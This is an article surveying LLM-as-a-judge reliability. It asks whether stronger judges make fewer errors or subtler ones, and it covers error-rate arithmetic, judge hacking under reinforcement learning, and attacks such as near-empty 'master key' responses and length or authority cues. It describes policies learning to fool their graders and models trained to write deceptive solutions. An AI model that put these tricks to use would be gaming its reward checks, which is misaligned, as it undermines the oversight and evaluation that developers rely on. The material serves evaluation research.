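# Are Stronger LLM Judges Fooled Less Often, or by Subtler Errors?

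## How LLM judges work and how their mistakes are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads an answer written by another system and accepts it, scores it or ranks it against other answers. Researchers use LLM judges to compare models, and developers use them in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward for a new model. As language models improve, so do the judges built from them. A stronger judge might simply accept fewer wrong answers, or it might also keep accepting some whose errors are harder to recognise. That would matter most when another model is being trained to produce answers that the judge accepts.

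Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice of using LLMs as judges and were the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) counted the evaluation methods used in 3,334 conference papers on language generation. Under 1% of papers used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation, but only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against human judgments.

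### What the judge reads and what it returns

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a particular prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the practice, lists what the prompt can include: the type of evaluation (one answer, a pair or a longer list), the criteria, the answer or answers to be judged, and sometimes a reference answer. The prompt can be very short. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave judges a school maths problem and a proposed solution, followed by "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." Other prompts include a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, the judge gets one criterion per call and returns pass or fail, so a strength on one point cannot offset a failure on another.

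A judge's simplest verdict is yes or no. It can also score a single answer or compare two answers and pick the better one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses whole-number scores from 0 to 9. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs to compare grows quickly (100 systems make 4,950 pairs), while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

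An LLM judge's yes-or-no verdict normally comes from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next word. Wang could therefore measure how much more probability each judge assigned to "Yes" than to "No", and count an answer as accepted when this measure passed a threshold, whose value determines how strict the judge is.

In reference-based judging, the prompt includes a correct answer, and the judge mostly has to compare the response with it. In reference-free judging, the judge isn't given a correct answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade maths answers, it failed in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. But a reference requires somebody to know the answer already, and people often use LLM judges because nobody has written one down. A reference-free judge may be able to work out the answer itself, but it can also end up measuring only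 how plausible a response looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that plausibility is all such a judge can measure, which is too strong as a general rule.

Judges also differ in whether they reason before giving a verdict. A direct-verdict judge produces its score immediately, while a reasoning judge first writes a chain of thought, in which it can redo a calculation or check a claim. The same model can often work either way, as the Qwen3 models do in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning takes much more compute. In those experiments, running the reasoning judge took as many machines as training the model it was grading.

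### Why developers rely on judges

A program can grade some tasks automatically, for example by running code against tests or comparing the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key. Such programs can't grade an essay, a research report or advice to a patient. People can grade these, but the work is slow and costs money.

Developers therefore divide the work between rule-based checks and LLM judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes using simple rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and is trained to judge as well as to answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a similar split, with rule-based checkers for logic and code and an LLM judge that marks each rubric item for a research report as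 satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. In such systems, the next model learns directly from the judge's mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes

Counting a judge's mistakes requires gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on correctness that come from an answer key or hidden tests and that the judge does not see. Where no key exists, researchers sometimes use a larger model's verdicts as the gold labels, as Liu and colleagues did with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These labels are less reliable because the larger model can be fooled too.

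Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. The numbers here are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All answers | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 76/80 = 0.95. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 12/20 = 0.60. The judge's discrimination is the TPR minus the FPR, here 0.35. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that ignores the answer scores 0.

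This judge agrees with the gold labels on 84 answers out of 100, even though it accepts most of the wrong ones. A judge that accepted every answer would agree on 80. When most answers are correct, agreement overstates how good lenient judges are. It also changes with the share of correct answers. If only 20 of the 100 answers were correct and the judge still accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates, agreement would drop to 51.

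Real judges show the same pattern. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these errors had little effect on overall accuracy. The pattern is even clearer in *MAM-AI* (2026), a report on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its judges decided whether answers met criteria that physicians had already marked. Always replying "met" agreed with the physicians 85.2% of the time. Llama-4 Maverick agreed 88.7% of the time but rejected only 44.6% of the unmet criteria, while GPT-5 agreed only 71.8% of the time but rejected 81.9% of them. GPT-5 nevertheless had the higher discrimination, about 0.52 compared with 0.41 for Maverick.

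*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's J. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for two models, the difference in their acceptance rates equals the difference in their true accuracy multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With the judge in the table, a true gap of 20 points would appear as a gap of 7. But discrimination alone doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. A judge with a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.05 also has a discrimination of 0.35 but would be much harder to fool, so the FPR needs reporting as well.

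TPR and FPR both depend on the threshold, and a stricter one lowers both. Judge AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 80 correct and 20 wrong answers make 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and an AUC of 0.80 would mean the judge puts about 1,280 of them in the right order. AUC needs graded scores, whereas TPR and FPR need only verdicts. All of these measures describe a judge on one pool of answers, and a different pool of wrong answers can give a very different FPR.

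### Selecting and training against a judge

A static test measures the judge on a fixed set of answers that nobody has tuned to it. A test under optimisation uses answers that a selection rule or a training run has pushed towards the judge's approval. The model that writes the answers is called the policy.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one that the judge rates highest, with no training at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the consequences exactly for a slightly simpler rule, which submits a random answer from among those the judge accepts. Let p be the chance that any one answer is correct. The chance that an answer is both correct and accepted is a = TPR × p, and the chance that the judge accepts it at all is s = a + FPR × (1 − p). The system then submits a correct answer with probability

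(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which does not change as more answers are drawn. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the N answers, which soon approaches 1 as N grows. With the judge from the table and a hard question with p = 0.20, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 20 answers is correct, but the system submits a correct one only 28% of the time, and drawing a thousand answers would not raise that figure. If the system instead keeps the top-scoring answer, the limit is the share of answers at the very top of the judge's scale that are correct, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. Measured error rates do predict how useful a judge will be for this kind of repeated sampling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairings of solver and judge, retrying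 each problem until the judge accepted an answer or ten attempts had passed. The gain expected from one round of judging tracked the real gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With human feedback, people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict those preferences, then train the policy to increase its predicted reward. With AI feedback, an LLM supplies the comparisons or assigns the reward directly. Wang and Liu and colleagues both use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats a few steps. The policy writes several answers to a question, eight in both experiments, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the policy to make answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. This process doesn't use gold labels,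 so if all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts two of them, the policy becomes more likely to produce those two.

Zhou writes the judge's overall acceptance rate as

accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR.

The acceptance rate can rise because the policy gets more answers right or because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers. With the table's judge and a policy that is right 20% of the time, the rate starts at 0.67. If training raises the FPR from 0.60 to 0.95, the acceptance rate rises to 0.95 while accuracy stays at 20%. This is an example of judge hacking, in which the judge's approval of a policy rises without a matching rise in correctness. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so judge hacking can inflate it only slightly when the policy is nearly always right.

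### What "stronger" can mean

People call a judge stronger when it has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), reasons for longer, is better at the task it grades, or is newer. These traits often go together, so it is easy to treat them as one thing.

Different measures of strength can rank judges differently, even among the small models that Wang tested. On the same policy's answers, before any training against the judges, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion had practically the same AUC, 0.842 and 0.844. A Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters, from a newer generation, solved slightly fewer of the maths problems than a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion (58.5% against 60.5%), yet its AUC was a little higher, 0.702 against 0.677. Wang computed no margin of error for that AUC difference, so it may be noise. Judges can also differ in both size and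 whether they reason before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues compared a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters to a direct-verdict judge with 14 billion, and neither is obviously the stronger before seeing how they perform.

A model that does a task well may still grade it badly. Zheng and colleagues show that GPT-4 misjudged an elementary maths problem it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. Jain and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote excellent feedback but accepted only 83.8% of other models' valid feedback, the lowest share of the 14 judges. Their data support a more favourable view of Gemini, which also rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback. Its discrimination, the share of valid feedback accepted minus the share of invalid feedback accepted, is therefore 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge that accepts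 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback.

Strength can also depend on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with physicians on five clinical tasks. On some tasks, the best judge agreed with the physicians as well as the physicians agreed with each other. No unmodified model reached that level on all five, and each had its own weaknesses.

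Another difficulty is that the judges studied are small. Those in Wang's training runs have at most 8 billion parameters, and those that Liu and colleagues trained have at most 14 billion. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which helps to grade its own training, has 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active at a time. Experiments on small judges cannot establish that a trend continues at that scale, though it may well do so.

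## What it would mean for errors to become subtler rather than fewer

The false positive rate (FPR) counts every accepted wrong answer equally, whether it is a page of confident padding or a long proof with one false step. Two judges with the same FPR can therefore accept very different answers. A judge with half the FPR of another may accept fewer wrong answers of every kind, or it may have stopped accepting crude errors while still accepting subtle ones as often. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the judge's error mix, which is the share of each kind of error among the wrong answers it accepts.

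An error is subtle if a competent person needs a lot of time or special knowledge to find it. The definition refers to people because an LLM judge can miss an error that any reader would notice.

### Four hypotheses

Suppose a developer replaces a weak judge with a stronger one. Four things could happen to the accepted errors.

| Hypothesis | Static test | Test under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors of every kind | The FPR falls and the error mix stays about the same | The FPR stays well below the weak judge's, with a similar error mix |
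| As many errors, but subtler | The FPR stays about the same, with fewer crude errors in the mix | The FPR climbs to about the weak judge's level, and people struggle to find the errors |
| Fewer errors, and subtler | The FPR falls, mostly because the judge rejects crude errors | The FPR ends below the weak judge's, and people take longer to find the errors |
| Different errors, not subtler | Some obvious errors pass the strong judge as often as the weak one, or more often | The policy settles on an error that a person would spot at once |

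"Fewer errors of every kind" here means that each kind falls by roughly the same proportion. If a judge almost stops accepting crude errors but accepts only slightly fewer hard-to-spot ones, every kind has become rarer, but the errors it still accepts are subtler on average. That case counts as "fewer errors, and subtler".

A static test is unlikely to show errors becoming subtler without becoming fewer. On a fixed set of answers, a judge that starts rejecting crude errors can keep the same FPR only by accepting more of the subtler ones, and there is no obvious reason why a stronger judge would do that. Training against the judge can produce this result more easily, because the policy can stop making the errors that the judge catches and make different ones.

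Errors may be different without being subtler. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that LLM judges have approved responses consisting only of a colon.

### A model of the error mix

Sort the wrong answers into kinds, numbered k. Let w_k be the share of wrong answers that are of kind k, and let f_k be the judge's acceptance rate for that kind. Then

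FPR = sum over all kinds k of w_k × f_k,

and kind k makes up w_k × f_k / FPR of the accepted errors. The shares w_k depend on the policy, and the acceptance rates f_k depend on the judge.

The numbers below are invented for illustration and cover three kinds of wrong answer. The first has only a surface cue in its favour, such as length or a cited authority. The second contains a slip that the judge could find by checking, such as a wrong sum. The third contains an error that the judge lacks the knowledge or skill to detect reliably.

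| Kind of wrong answer | Share at first | Weak judge accepts | Strong judge accepts | Share after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Findable slip | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Error beyond the judge | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At first, the weak judge's FPR is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.58, and the strong judge's FPR is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.204. Errors beyond the judge make up 24% of what the weak judge wrongly accepts and 59% of what the strong judge wrongly accepts.

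Out of every 100 wrong answers, the strong judge accepts 12 with hard errors, while the weak judge accepts 14. Someone who read only the accepted errors might still conclude that the strong judge had a new problem with hard errors, because it filters out the crude ones and the accepted errors that remain are subtler. A subtler mix of errors is therefore not a sign of harm by itself, and researchers should also report how many errors of each kind get through.

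If optimisation shifts the shares to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the weak judge's FPR rises to 0.675 and the strong judge's to 0.51. The weak judge now accepts 1.3 times as many wrong answers as the strong one, down from 2.8 times. Per 100 wrong answers, the strong judge accepts 48 with errors beyond its ability, up from 12. Neither judge has changed, but optimisation has shifted the policy's answers towards the errors that both are worst at catching. A strong judge's large advantage in a static test can therefore shrink under optimisation.

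The example uses the same shifted shares for both judges to keep the arithmetic simple. In practice, a policy trained against the weak judge would have less incentive to change those shares, because that judge accepts all three kinds at similar rates.

Acceptance rates differ by kind of error in real judges. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions? (2026)* planted eight types of clinical fault and measured the judges' discrimination on each. It was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but between 0.45 and 0.74 for missing steps and misused clinical evidence. The rates also depend on the prompt, so each f_k describes a judge together with its prompt. In *Critical or Compliant? (2025)*, detection of omissions ranged from 31% to 90% across three judge prompts, one of which told the judge to look for missing premises.

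With fixed acceptance rates, the FPR in this model can't exceed the highest f_k, which is 0.60 for the strong judge. But it can rise much higher in real training runs. When Wang trained policies against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the judge's FPR rose from about 0.5 to at least 0.98. Either almost all the wrong answers moved into some narrower kind that the judge nearly always accepts, or the policies learned to write the same kinds of error more convincingly. Researchers who sort errors into a few broad kinds can't easily tell which happened.

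### Filtering and displacement

Running two judges on the same fixed answers isolates filtering, because the shares w_k are the same for both judges. Detecting displacement requires comparing the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, sorted into the same kinds.

Training doesn't have to change the mix of accepted errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training that rewards a policy while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

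old probability × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the verdict is yes or no, every accepted answer to a question gets the same boost. Two accepted wrong answers that started at odds of 3 to 1 remain at 3 to 1. The FPR still rises, because rejected answers become rarer, but the mix of accepted answers to each question stays as it was.

Real training departs from this ideal. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's static FPR fixed. Before this training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share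 ended at 16%, not clearly above where it started. With a larger learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on all of them, and rejection makes it less likely to. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model. They also compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the wrong answer shared across problems left the model up to 38 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, though a static test would have scored the repairs equally. The experiment used a rule-based checker and errors that the researchers had planted, so it shows that displacement can depend on how many problems an error works on, but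 not how often this happens with LLM judges.

A policy also has to produce an error before training can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi find that a checker's random mistakes mostly slow learning, while mistakes the policy can learn to trigger can make the policy collapse. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a flaw that rewarded its trigger only half the time. So a high f_k is dangerous mainly when the policy already makes such errors fairly often and the judge accepts them more reliably than the policy's other answers.

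The shares can also shift without any training against the judge, because a better model writes the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers. On maths problems, a Qwen2.5 judge with 72 billion parameters accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible errors, while the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Harder problems probably don't explain the difference, because the researchers compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, and they found no clear link between a problem's difficulty and the rejection of wrong answers. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge in rejecting wrong answers also narrowed as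 the models writing the answers improved.

The best evidence that stronger judges make fewer errors of every kind comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and counted a credit as wrong when three frontier models all rejected it. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits, yet the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Across all runs, 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to content the answer never stated, and 29% to loose matches, such as an answer that was only on the right general topic.

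The stronger judge's advantage didn't shrink in this experiment. Before training, GPT-4o-mini made about two to four times as many false positives as gpt-oss-120b, although the researchers counted them slightly differently at that stage. But an error that also fools one of the three frontier models isn't counted, so the subtlest errors may be missing from the data. The categories don't measure subtlety either, because they describe how the judge went wrong, and an unmet half of a criterion can be obvious or easy to overlook.

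Wang's results fall in between. For the smaller policy, the FPR rose from 0.45 to 0.99 with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and from 0.16 to 0.47 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. The stronger judge's advantage shrank as a ratio, from 2.8 to 2.1, partly because an FPR can't exceed 1, but grew as a difference, from 29 to 52 percentage points.

### How to measure subtlety

The most direct measure of an error's subtlety is how long people need to find it, or how often they find it within a time limit. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a time limit in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Over several rounds, they trained a small judge to recognise wrong solutions to school maths problems and a larger model to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. The judge became harder to fool, while contractors with 45 seconds per solution became worse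 at judging the wrong solutions. This is what we would expect if errors became fewer and subtler, though the judge became stronger through training on deceptive answers, without getting larger. The researchers warn that this part of the human study was a pilot with design flaws.

Time limits also make badly written answers harder to judge. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get correct final answers, its solutions became long and hard to read, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. A person may take a long time over an answer because the error is well hidden or because the text is badly written.

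How hard an error is to detect also depends on what the reader knows. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text (2026)* grades errors by how hard they are to detect, and gives the example of a record human body weight of "635 g" instead of "635 kg". A reader can see that this is wrong without knowing the record, but would have to know or look up the true figure to catch "625 kg". Careful human checking also takes a long time. *Hard2Verify (2025)*, a benchmark of advanced maths solutions with every step marked, took over 500 hours of human work.

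An easier way to measure subtlety is to check whether other judges miss the error too. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks (2026)* collected eight model votes on each proof. People found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that all eight votes had passed, and in 30.2% of those that seven had passed. Errors were therefore rarer after a unanimous vote. Those that remained may well be subtler, but these figures don't measure that.

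Models can share a weakness that people lack. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capability increases, and that harder questions explain little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. So a panel of strong judges may all miss the same error, even one that a person would easily see. In *Just Type It in Isabelle! (2026)*, an AI agent drafted mathematical proofs and reviewed its own work, but a human expert found many wrong assumptions and faulty definitions that the reviews had missed.

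Judges from different developers can also make very different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios? (2026)* found that the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. An error that one judge misses may be easy for another to catch, so the choice of panel partly decides which errors count as subtle. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles (2026)* defined difficulty in this circular way, labelling 245 test items as hard because at least one of the seven judges under test had got them wrong. Invented facts were the planted error in 62% of those items, compared with 28% of a second hard set, which a model built by adding distractions to the answers.

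When several judges disagree with the human label in the same way, they are sometimes right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* gave three LLM judges 84 items that a cheaper grading model had confidently marked wrong. The judges repeated its mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible reason is that the grading criteria clearly supported the answer all the models gave rather than the human label.

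Researchers can also classify the mistakes. In *AdvancedMathBench (2026)*, experts separate fatal errors in a proof from those a small correction would fix, and mark the first fatal step. Such labels are easier to compare between experiments than reading times, but an error's severity and type don't reliably indicate how subtle it is. A fatal error can be obvious, and a wrong number can be easy or hard to catch. In the clinical study, judges were good at spotting wrong doses, but their discrimination was only 0.45 on misreported clinical values, even when they could see the full record. Labels also depend on who assigns them, and Wang's come from a single language model.

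Kirchner and colleagues tried to measure how much of an answer is wrong, without classifying the mistakes. GPT-4 scored small portions of each deceptive solution for validity. Over the training rounds, the average score rose while the lowest score in each solution stayed very low, so the flaws were shrinking to a small part of otherwise sound work. The low scores also mean that GPT-4 could still detect those flaws. If GPT-4 missed a solution's flaws, this method would score the solution as sound.

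## Surface cues and trigger phrases

Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether padding an answer could fool LLM judges. They took answers that contained a numbered list, had a model reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded copy before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model usually failed, while GPT-4 rarely did. These results suggested that crude attacks would stop working as judges improved.

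A surface cue such as length is not evidence of correctness, so it should lose its effect if stronger judges make fewer errors of every kind, or fewer and subtler ones. If such cues keep working, stronger judges still make mistakes that any reader would catch. In later tests, some cues have almost stopped working on strong judges, but certain near-empty answers fool large models more often than smaller ones from the same family.

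### Answers with almost nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested responses that contain no answer. They noticed the weakness in their judge when a policy they were training stopped solving problems and wrote little more than a stock opening phrase. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, marked about 90% of these responses correct.

They then assembled ten such responses. Four are a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six are short phrases that announce a solution without giving one, three of them in languages other than English. The questions came from five benchmarks, two with general questions and three with maths problems: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder school maths (MATH) and a difficult American competition (AIME). There were 18,252 questions in total, so each judge gave more than 180,000 verdicts.

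The prompt gave each judge the question and a reference answer, and the reference should have made the task easy. It also told the general-purpose models to say no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. Every response was wrong, so each acceptance was a false positive. The last column below gives the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one response on one benchmark | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
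|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does little to predict how often it accepts near-empty responses. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, yet the Qwen model accepts more than four times as many of these responses, averaged across benchmarks. Rates for the same judge also vary widely between benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the responses on one set of general questions and 28.2% on the AIME. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, accepted 17.6% on school arithmetic and only 0.4% on the AIME.

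A person would immediately reject all ten responses, so these results are the clearest evidence that a judge that is better in general can still make different errors rather than subtler ones.

#### Why mid-sized judges did better

Zhao and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest FPR, but only because it was hardly judging at all. Its agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers was a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The FPR rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The 14-billion model had a lower FPR than the 72-billion one and agreed with human verdicts equally well, with a kappa of 0.88 for both.

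This pattern comes from one model family. The small and large Llama-3 models were both easy to fool, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models. The results show that size alone does not protect a judge, but not that mid-sized judges are safer in general.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a different mechanism for each model size. The smallest model mostly checks whether the response and the reference look the same, so it rejects almost everything. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters detect a loose similarity in meaning but can't verify it, so they accept too many responses. Those with 7 to 14 billion can compare the two properly. The largest tend to solve the question themselves and accept the response if their own solution matches the reference, without comparing the response to either.

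The researchers tested the last part of this explanation by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge could no longer solve it. The average FPR of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 54.0% to zero on the AIME.

Another of their experiments supports the explanation, although they don't cite it as evidence. They let four judges reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table gives the average FPR with a direct verdict, then with reasoning and voting.

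| Judge | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder school maths (MATH) | Competition maths (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

With reasoning, every judge accepted near-empty responses most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. This pattern would be expected if a judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. The most striking case is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which resisted the attack on school arithmetic without reasoning but not with it.

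Solving the question can't be the whole explanation, however. When they gave direct verdicts, the Llama-3 models were about as easy to fool on the AIME as on school arithmetic, although they should be able to solve far fewer AIME problems. And on NaturalReasoning, one of the two sets of general questions, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 62.3% of the responses when it saw the question and still accepted 50.1% when the researchers removed it, which left the judge with no question to solve. Removing the question is also impractical for many general questions, because the judge needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

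#### The retrained judge

To reduce these false positives, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. Each new example contained only the first sentence of a model's solution, which typically restates the task, and was labelled wrong. None matched the ten test responses. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data, which brought the average false positive rate to 0.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers rose from 0.80 to 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

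Most of the improvement seems to come from training on judged answers in general. An earlier judge, built from the same 7-billion-parameter model with the original 160,000 examples, already had an average FPR of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the unmodified model. The extra examples helped most in the worst cases, cutting the highest FPR for any response on any benchmark from 11.5% to 2.9%. The specialised judges also used a different prompt from the general-purpose models, which may account for part of the gap.

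A judge that is almost never fooled by ten known responses may still be fooled by others. When the researchers searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their own, they quickly found new ones that worked. Six of these fooled GPT-4o between 5.4% and 26.3% of the time on average, depending on the benchmark, but the researchers don't report testing the retrained judges this way. They also leave open whether those judges would be fooled by phrases that normally come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work.

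Gupta and Joshi describe a more aggressive search that looks for trigger words in the judge's output probabilities. It pushed the FPR above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, because the words it finds need not resemble anything a policy would write. More natural additions to an answer produced FPRs of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models, but at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models.

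The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025, so the rates may be quite different for 2026 models. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey still quotes the 2025 averages. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which tricks a policy will discover in training. It reuses one of the opening phrases, and its judges include a small specialised verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Its researchers trained a policy against a judge only if the judge accepted at least one test string about 10% of the time, because a rarer reward would have little influence over 300 training steps. Every unmodified general-purpose model in the first table above exceeds that rate for at least one response on at least one benchmark.

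### Cues added to real answers

Most surface cues accompany a real answer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that measures how strongly 12 such cues affect a judge. They started from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For style cues, such as length or a confident tone, a language model rewrote both answers, adding the cue to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For other cues, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt, such as a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. A second model discarded rewritten pairs in which the worse answer had become the better one. Two human experts checked a sample of 100 remaining pairs and found the original order intact in 97.

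The main measure is the flip rate, the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present. A judge that ignored the cue completely would have a flip rate near zero. The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with three much stronger ones.

| Cue in favour of the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
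| Specific-sounding detail | 45.5% | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Cited authority | 28.2% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Confident tone | 35.3% | 10.3% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| Greater length | 66.0% | 30.5% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
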